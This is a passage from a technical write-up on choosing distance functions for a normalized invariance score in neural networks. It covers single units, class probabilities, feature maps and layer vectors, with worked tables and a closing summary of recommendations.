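However, two peaks along a row wouldn't prove that a unit switches suddenly. If a unit's value follows the cosine of the rotation angle, it changes smoothly but most slowly near its highest and lowest points, so evenly spaced angles produce a distribution with a peak at each end. The outermost tenth of the range (a twentieth at each end) contains 29% of the values, while the middle tenth contains 6%.

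The dip test can also detect only the clearest peaks in a row of 25 rotations. A better experiment would rotate a small number of images in fine steps and plot each unit's value against the angle. For example, 100 images at 360 angles would require 36,000 runs of the network, compared with 250,000 for 10,000 images at 25 angles.

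## Which distance suits which activation

ND accepts any distance function, and a sensible choice depends on whether the activation is a single number, a list of class probabilities, a feature map or a long vector. Most of the advice rests on reasoning rather than experiments, since there seem to be no published comparisons of distance functions on the individual units of a trained network.

### Single units

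Four distances cover most cases for two values $x$ and $y$ of one unit:

- the squared difference, $(x-y)^2$
- the absolute difference, $|x-y|$
- the capped difference, which is the smaller of $|x-y|$ and a cap $c$
- the threshold indicator, which is 1 if exactly one of the two values is above a threshold $u$, and 0 otherwise

| Pair of values | Squared | Absolute | Capped at 2 | Indicator, threshold 5 |
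|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 2 | 1 |

The squared difference suits a unit whose activations have a single peak and light tails, and we can compute it as NV. The absolute difference is a safer default when the activations have heavy tails, or a spike at zero with a long tail, because a few extreme values affect it less. This advice follows from the statistical theory of the Gini mean difference, and nobody has tested it on invariance scores.

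The capped difference is the same for all gaps larger than the cap. It suits a unit with several peaks if we know roughly how wide each peak is, since the cap should be close to that width. Only constructed examples support this.

The indicator depends only on which side of the threshold a value falls. It suits a unit whose "on" and "off" values are separated by an empty gap, because the exact position of the threshold then hardly matters. If many values lie near the threshold, tiny changes count as full switches, such as a change from 4.9 to 5.1 when the threshold is 5. After a ReLU, zero is a natural threshold because it separates images that activate the unit from images that don't, and it stays the same if we rescale the unit. This advice is also based on reasoning alone.

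The indicator takes little computation. If a share $p$ of the values in a row is above the threshold, then $D = 2p(1-p)$, so a unit that fires for 5 of 25 rotations has $D = 2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. $D$ is twice the population variance of a variable that is 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't. A program can therefore replace every activation with 0 or 1 and compute NV without comparing any pairs.

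### Class probabilities

A classifier usually ends with a *softmax*, a function that turns its final values into probabilities that add up to 1. We can treat the whole list of probabilities as one activation and use a distance designed for probability distributions. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, sets out the usual options. For two outputs $p$ and $q$, with probabilities $p_c$ and $q_c$ for class $c$, three of them are

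$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|, \qquad H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \left(\sqrt{p_c} - \sqrt{q_c}\right)^2},$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}}, \qquad m_c = \frac{p_c + q_c}{2}.$$

These are the *total variation distance* (written $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ and unrelated to transformation variance), the *Hellinger distance* and the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. All three range from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no class in common. Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two outputs assign to the same group of classes.

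The table compares them with Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, on four invented changes in a classifier's output.

| Change in the output | Total variation | Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 50% and dog 50%, to cat 60% and dog 40% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Cat 100%, to cat 90% and dog 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Cat 100%, to dog 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
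| Spread evenly over 50 breeds of dog, to spread evenly over 50 kinds of bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The last row shows the problem with Euclidean distance. The prediction has changed completely, but the probability of each of the 100 classes changes by only 0.02, and squaring makes such small changes nearly zero. The Euclidean distance is therefore only slightly larger for this complete change than for a shift of ten percentage points between cat and dog.

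In the first two rows, ten percentage points move from one class to another, so total variation is the same for both. Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon distances are much higher when a class goes from impossible to possible, so they suit tasks where small probabilities matter, such as diagnosing a rare but dangerous disease.

These distances can't differ without limit. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) gives inequalities that, with total variation defined as above, become

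$$H^2 \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{2}\,H.$$

A total variation of 0.10 therefore allows a Hellinger distance from 0.07 to 0.32. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects such bounds for ten measures. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on more efficient model evaluation, derives similar bounds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance. The paper is unrelated to the distance-components test, also called DISCO.

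The choice of distance affects ND only when the network spreads its probability over several classes. If every output puts all its probability on one class, any two outputs are either identical or completely different, and every distance in the table gives the same ND. With total variation, TD is then the chance that two versions of an image get different labels, and SD is the chance that two images do. For example, if 5% of the pairs of rotated versions get different labels and there are ten equally common predicted classes, SD is 0.9 and ND is $0.05/0.9 \approx 0.06$.

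A little indirect evidence suggests that changing the distance doesn't change the conclusions. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how people and language models distribute their answers over the possible solutions to puzzles. Under all three distances tested, every pair of models was closer together than any model was to the human answers. But this gap may have been large enough to show up under almost any measure, and the experiment didn't involve transformed inputs.

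None of the three accounts for how similar the classes are, so a change from husky to malamute counts as much as a change from husky to lorry. This is a serious drawback when the classes have an order. If a network predicts a person's age in years, total variation is 1 whether a confident prediction moves from 30 to 31 or from 30 to 70. The *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move, is 1 year in the first case and 40 years in the second. For ordered classes one unit apart, Wu's formula for it reduces to the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions.

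### Feature maps

We can score a feature map position by position, averaging TD and SD across positions before dividing, as Quiroga and colleagues do, or we can compare whole maps with a single distance.

#### Why the averages come before the ratio

Suppose a map has four positions. Three have a TD of 1 and an SD of 10. The fourth, at the border, where the images are almost always black, has a TD of 0.5 and an SD of 0.001.

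| SD at the border position | Average of the four ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 125.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 12.6 | 0.12 |

Three quarters of the map has a ratio of 0.1, but the border position determines the average of the ratios. The SD at that position is also close to zero, so a few unusual images could change it tenfold. That would change the average of the ratios too, but would barely change the ratio of the averages.

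Quiroga and colleagues' formula for distances averages over positions before calculating ND, though the sentence introducing it describes calculating ND at each position and then summing. The formula is the version to follow. They also considered taking the minimum or maximum over positions instead of the mean. Feature maps are mostly inactive, so the minimum would make almost any map look invariant, while the maximum could have the opposite problem.

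The ratio of the averages also has a weakness, because it gives the most weight to positions with large activations. If the objects are always in the centre of the image, the score mainly reflects the centre of the map.

If the distance between two maps is the sum of the absolute or squared differences at each position, comparing whole maps gives exactly the same ND as comparing them position by position, because the order of the sums doesn't matter. A whole-map distance can give a different result only when it can't be split into a sum over positions, as with cosine similarity or a distance that first lines up the two maps.

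#### When the map moves with the image

Many feature maps are equivariant, so when an object moves to the right, its peak in the map does too. A distance that compares the same position in both maps treats this as a change. Consider a strip of four positions with one peak:

| | Map | Mean absolute difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 9, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Peak moves one place | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 4.5 |
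| Peak disappears | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.25 |

The moved peak scores twice as badly as the missing one, even though the network keeps the feature intact when the peak moves and loses it entirely when the peak is missing. The score of 4.5 correctly measures strict invariance, since the values have changed, but it doesn't show that the network handles shifts badly.

To test for equivariance, we can apply the same shift to the original map before comparing, which reduces the distance for the moved peak to 0. This requires knowing how the map should move, and rotations by angles such as 45 degrees cause small errors because the rotated grid doesn't line up with the original. If we only need to know whether the feature is present somewhere, we can compare the maximum of each map. The distance is again 0 for the moved peak, and it is 9 for the missing peak. The suggestion to compare maximums is based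 on reasoning alone.

#### The Fréchet Inception Distance

For comparing whole maps, Quiroga and colleagues suggest a "semantic distance measure such as the Frechet-Inception distance" (FID). *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to evaluate programs that generate images. It compares a set of real images with a set of generated ones:

1. Run every image through Inception-v3, a trained image classifier, and record the 2,048 activations in its second-to-last layer.
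2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to the activations of each set. This means calculating a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Calculate the distance between the two fitted distributions:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

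ND requires a distance that can score one pair of maps, and FID can't do this because a single map has no covariance. If we set the covariance to zero, the formula reduces to the squared Euclidean distance between two Inception vectors. The average of that distance over all pairs is twice a variance, so we would be measuring variance again, in the features of a different network. Inception-v3 also learned from colour photographs, so there is little reason to expect it to produce useful features for a small grid of activations.

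We could use FID to compare two sets of maps, such as all the upright ones with all the rotated ones. This compares columns of the sample-transformation matrix, so it can't detect when images swap values. FID is also weaker than the energy distance, because it uses only means and covariances. When each activation is a single number, FID is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. A unit with two equal peaks at 0 and 10 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its FID from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is 0. Using FID would therefore bring back the assumption of a single peak that Quiroga and colleagues wanted to avoid.

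Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Rethinking FID* by moving four blended bell curves apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The distance from the starting blend stayed at 0.0 when measured in a way that assumes normal distributions, but a kernel-based distance rose from 0 to 244.9. They also expected Inception's activations to form at least one cluster for each of the 1,000 classes it learned to recognise, and three statistical tests on its activations for 30,000 photographs firmly rejected a normal distribution.

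The errors can cause FID to rank image generators differently from human raters. Jayasumana and colleagues asked people to compare images from a full image generator with images from a version that stopped early. The raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases and the early-stopped one in 6.9%, but the early-stopped version had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40 (lower is better).

### Layer vectors

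For a whole layer, the activation is a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Three common distances between vectors $x$ and $y$ are

$$d_E = \|x - y\|, \qquad d_C = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad d_M = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y)}.$$

The three distances are *Euclidean*, *cosine* and *Mahalanobis*. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. Mahalanobis distance divides the difference in each direction by how much the layer's activations normally vary in that direction, as given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

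#### What cosine leaves out

Cosine distance ignores the length of the activation vectors. If rotating an image halves every activation in a layer, the cosine distance is 0 even though every value has changed, so cosine distance tests something weaker than invariance.

The length of an activation vector can carry information, which cosine distance ignores. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of a language model's internal vectors to predict whether the model's answer is correct. On Qwen3 reasoning models, Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine, and one cosine version often did worse than chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine was sometimes as good as Euclidean distance or better.

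#### A few very large coordinates

Language model activations often have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, and both Euclidean and cosine distance can depend mostly on these. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these *massive activations* as pervasive and traces their appearance to a single coordinate in the input to one feedforward block. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B they appear suddenly at one layer, on the first token of the text, and persist through later layers.

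The size of the problem varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

A coordinate that is large in every vector dominates cosine similarity, even if it never changes. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate it would be 0. A constant coordinate doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels in the difference between vectors, but a coordinate that varies much more than the others dominates the distance.

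The cosine problem is easy to run into. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging all the token vectors gave a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, because the first token dominated the average. Leaving that token out solved the problem. Vision models can have a similar problem. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) found that tokens with very large values look alike across different images because the same coordinates are large in all of them.

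The denominator of ND partly corrects for high similarity between unrelated inputs. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2. If paraphrases had a similarity of 0.998, the cosine distances would be 0.002 for paraphrases and 0.004 for random sentences. ND would then be 0.5, even though 0.998 alone suggests near-perfect invariance. Studies that report raw similarities need a similar baseline. For example, *TokDrift* (2025) uses cosine similarity to measure how a language model's internal vectors change when code is rewritten without changing its meaning. We can call such a similarity high only after comparing it with the similarity between unrelated pieces of code.

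Dividing one tiny distance by another requires precise arithmetic. Language models often use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can't represent any value between about 0.996 and 1. A program should therefore convert the vectors to a more precise format before calculating cosines.

The next example shows how one highly variable unit affects Euclidean distance. A layer has 101 units with bell-shaped activations. One unit has an SV of 10,000 and a TV of 100, so its NV is 0.01. The other 100 each have an SV of 1 and a TV of 0.5, so their NV is 0.5.

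| Distance for the whole layer | ND | Root of ND where the distance is squared |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared Euclidean, after dividing each unit by its standard deviation across images | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With squared Euclidean distance, a single unit makes the layer look almost invariant. Using the sum of absolute differences instead reduces that unit's influence, and standardising the units removes nearly all of it.

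#### Evidence from text embeddings

Parupudi provides the best evidence on this choice. The study tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, using seven datasets to check how well each measure agreed with labelled judgements about sentence pairs.

In ten of the models, no coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. On these, the best alternative improved on cosine by an average of 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. In the other nine, at least one coordinate exceeded 1%, and the improvement was 0.055. A measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates gained 0.053, and the sum of absolute differences gained 0.028. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

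To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each vector. In the nine affected models, this raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%.

This is good evidence that dominant coordinates distort cosine and Euclidean distance, and that absolute differences help. It is indirect evidence about invariance, because a measure that matches human judgments of sentence similarity won't necessarily give the best ND. Parupudi also tried converting each vector into a probability distribution and using Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance. These measures did much worse than cosine on the nine affected models, so they are best kept for activations that are already probabilities.

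Removing the large coordinates altogether can discard information the model uses. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that unusually large coordinates in the last layer of many language models help them predict frequent words. A score that leaves these coordinates out describes only the invariance of the rest of the layer, so it makes sense to report it alongside a score for the full layer.

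#### What Mahalanobis distance does to ND

Mahalanobis distance extends standardisation to units that vary together. Suppose we take $\Sigma$ to be the average covariance down the columns, and write $\Sigma_T$ for the average covariance along the rows. If we use the squared distance and leave out self-pairs, the mean distance between images is always $2k$ in a layer with $k$ units, and

$$\mathrm{ND} = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_T\right).$$

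This is the average NV over $k$ directions that are uncorrelated across images. Unlike the NV of individual units, it stays the same after any reversible linear change of coordinates.

With squared Euclidean distance, the measure is a layer's total TV divided by its total SV. This is a ratio of averages, and it is sensitive to the largest coordinates. With Mahalanobis distance, the measure is an average of ratios, so directions that barely vary between images can dominate it. Feature maps have the same drawback.

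Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of data. A layer with 4,096 units has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimated matrix has no inverse unless there are more images than units. Even with 10,000 images and normally distributed activations, the estimated inverse is on average 69% too large. Standardising each unit separately is usually more practical because it requires only one variance per unit. This advice follows from the algebra, and none of the invariance experiments covered here used Mahalanobis distance.

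### An equivariance score that leaves the distance open

Kvinge and colleagues built the choice of distance into their definition. Let $G$ be a group of transformations, such as the eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees, and let $X$ be a set of images. Their *empirical equivariance deviation* of a network or layer $f$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(f, G) = \frac{1}{|X|\,|G|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{g \in G} m\left(f(gx),\ g\hat f(x)\right),$$

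where $m$ is any distance between outputs. The term $g\hat f(x)$ is the output we would expect for the transformed image. If the output should rotate with the image, it is the original output, rotated. If the output shouldn't change at all, it is the average output over all the rotations. Kvinge and colleagues used a different $m$ for each part of a network:

| Part of the network | Distance $m$ | Divided by a typical value for different images? |
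|---|---|---|
| Feature maps | Negative cosine similarity, averaged over the maps | No |
| Vector passed to the classifier | Euclidean distance or negative cosine similarity | Yes |
| Class probabilities | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average output | No |

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the sum $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/m_c)$ that appears in the Jensen–Shannon formula. It depends on the order of the two outputs and can be infinite, but comparing each output with the average output keeps it finite. *DISCO* defines the Jensen–Shannon divergence for all eight rotations together as the average of these divergences.

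The main experiment compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks that have rotation built into their design. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten of each on randomly rotated handwritten digits. They left out the 9s because an upside-down 6 looks like one. All the networks were more than 98% accurate. Each score used 50 images, plus another 200 to estimate the typical distance between different images.

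The feature maps of the networks with built-in rotation followed the rotation of the image much more closely than those of the ordinary networks, though less so in deeper layers. The ordinary networks' maps didn't become more equivariant during training, even though their later vectors and class probabilities became more invariant. These networks therefore seem to become invariant mainly in their final layers, without first learning maps that rotate with the image.

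The choice of distance also affected a comparison of starting weights. Kvinge and colleagues trained four network designs to classify ships in overhead images, starting either from random weights or from weights already trained on everyday photographs. The networks that started from random weights were more invariant by Euclidean distance between the later vectors, but the divergence between class probabilities showed no clear pattern.

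Some of the disagreement between distances may come from how the score uses cosine. As defined, it divides one similarity by another, which isn't the same as dividing two distances. Take two invented networks:

| | Similarity to the average over rotations | Similarity between different images | Negative ratio of similarities | Ratio of cosine distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.95 | 0.50 | −1.90 | 0.10 |
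| Network B | 0.99 | 0.80 | −1.24 | 0.05 |

Lower scores mean more invariance in both of the last two columns. The ratio of similarities makes A look more invariant, while the ratio of distances makes B look more invariant. This discrepancy could have contributed to the surprising result that ordinary networks looked more invariant than those with built-in rotation when the score used cosine similarity. That result is worth recalculating with cosine distances.

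The score for class probabilities has no denominator, so it can't distinguish invariance from an untrained network's lack of response to its input. Dividing by the typical divergence between outputs for different images would show whether the output depends on the image.

To check their scores, Kvinge and colleagues trained 15 networks with randomly rotated images and 15 without. In the appendix, they report lower deviations for the networks trained *without* rotation and take this as confirmation. Lower deviations mean more invariance, so they probably swapped the two groups in that sentence.

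### Comparing ND across distances

ND values computed with different distances are on different scales. For example, the squared difference gives a ratio of squares, so we need to take the square root of its ND before comparing it with the ND from the absolute difference.

Some distances behave like squares even though their formulas contain no obvious square. Cosine distance is one of them, since it is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Suppose that rotation typically turns a layer's vector by 10 degrees and that the vectors of different images are 60 degrees apart:

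| Distance | Rotation | Different images | ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle in degrees | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Euclidean, after scaling to length 1 | 0.174 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Cosine distance | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The square root of the last ND is again 0.17. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the squared Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence also behave like squared distances for small changes. Taking the square root of their ND makes it roughly comparable with the ND of ordinary distances. Distances with a cap or threshold have no such conversion, because their ND depends on where the cap or threshold lies.

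If we exclude self-pairs, every distance still gives 0 for exact invariance and 1 for noise, but the values in between depend on the distance. We can therefore compare two distances by checking whether they rank units or layers in the same order, rather than by comparing their scores.

This limits one advantage that Quiroga and colleagues see in ND, the freedom to use a specialised distance for each type of layer. If the convolutional layers used absolute differences and the output used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a drop in ND at the output might come only from the change of distance. A practical solution is to compute the same distance for every layer, such as the absolute difference, and report the specialised distances separately.

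### Choosing a distance

| Activation | Distance | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with one peak and light tails | Squared difference, computed as NV | Exact and cheap | Good: algebra, and experiments with NV on trained networks |
| Unit with heavy tails, or a spike at zero and a long tail | Absolute difference | Gives extreme values less influence | Moderate: statistical theory, but no tests on invariance scores |
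| Unit with several peaks of known width | Difference capped near that width | Limits the effect of gaps between peaks | Weak: constructed examples only |
| Unit with clear "on" and "off" values | Threshold indicator | Counts switches and ignores small drifts | Reasoning alone |
| Class probabilities | Total variation, or Hellinger or Jensen–Shannon if small probabilities matter | Doesn't depend on how many classes share the probability | Moderate: mathematics, and one indirect comparison |
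| Probabilities of ordered classes | Wasserstein distance | Takes account of how far a prediction moves | Reasoning alone |
| Feature map that should stay the same | Absolute difference, averaged over positions before dividing | Keeps inactive positions from dominating | Moderate: arithmetic, but no direct comparison |
| Feature map that should move with the image | Cosine similarity after moving the original map to match | Separates movement from loss of the feature | Moderate: experiments by Kvinge and colleagues |
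| Layer vector without dominant coordinates | Euclidean distance, or cosine if length doesn't matter | Simple, and alternatives add little | Moderate: Parupudi's results on sentence similarity |
| Layer vector with dominant coordinates | Sum of absolute differences, or Euclidean distance after standardising each unit | Keeps a few coordinates from determining the score | Moderate for absolute differences, from the same results; algebra alone for standardising |
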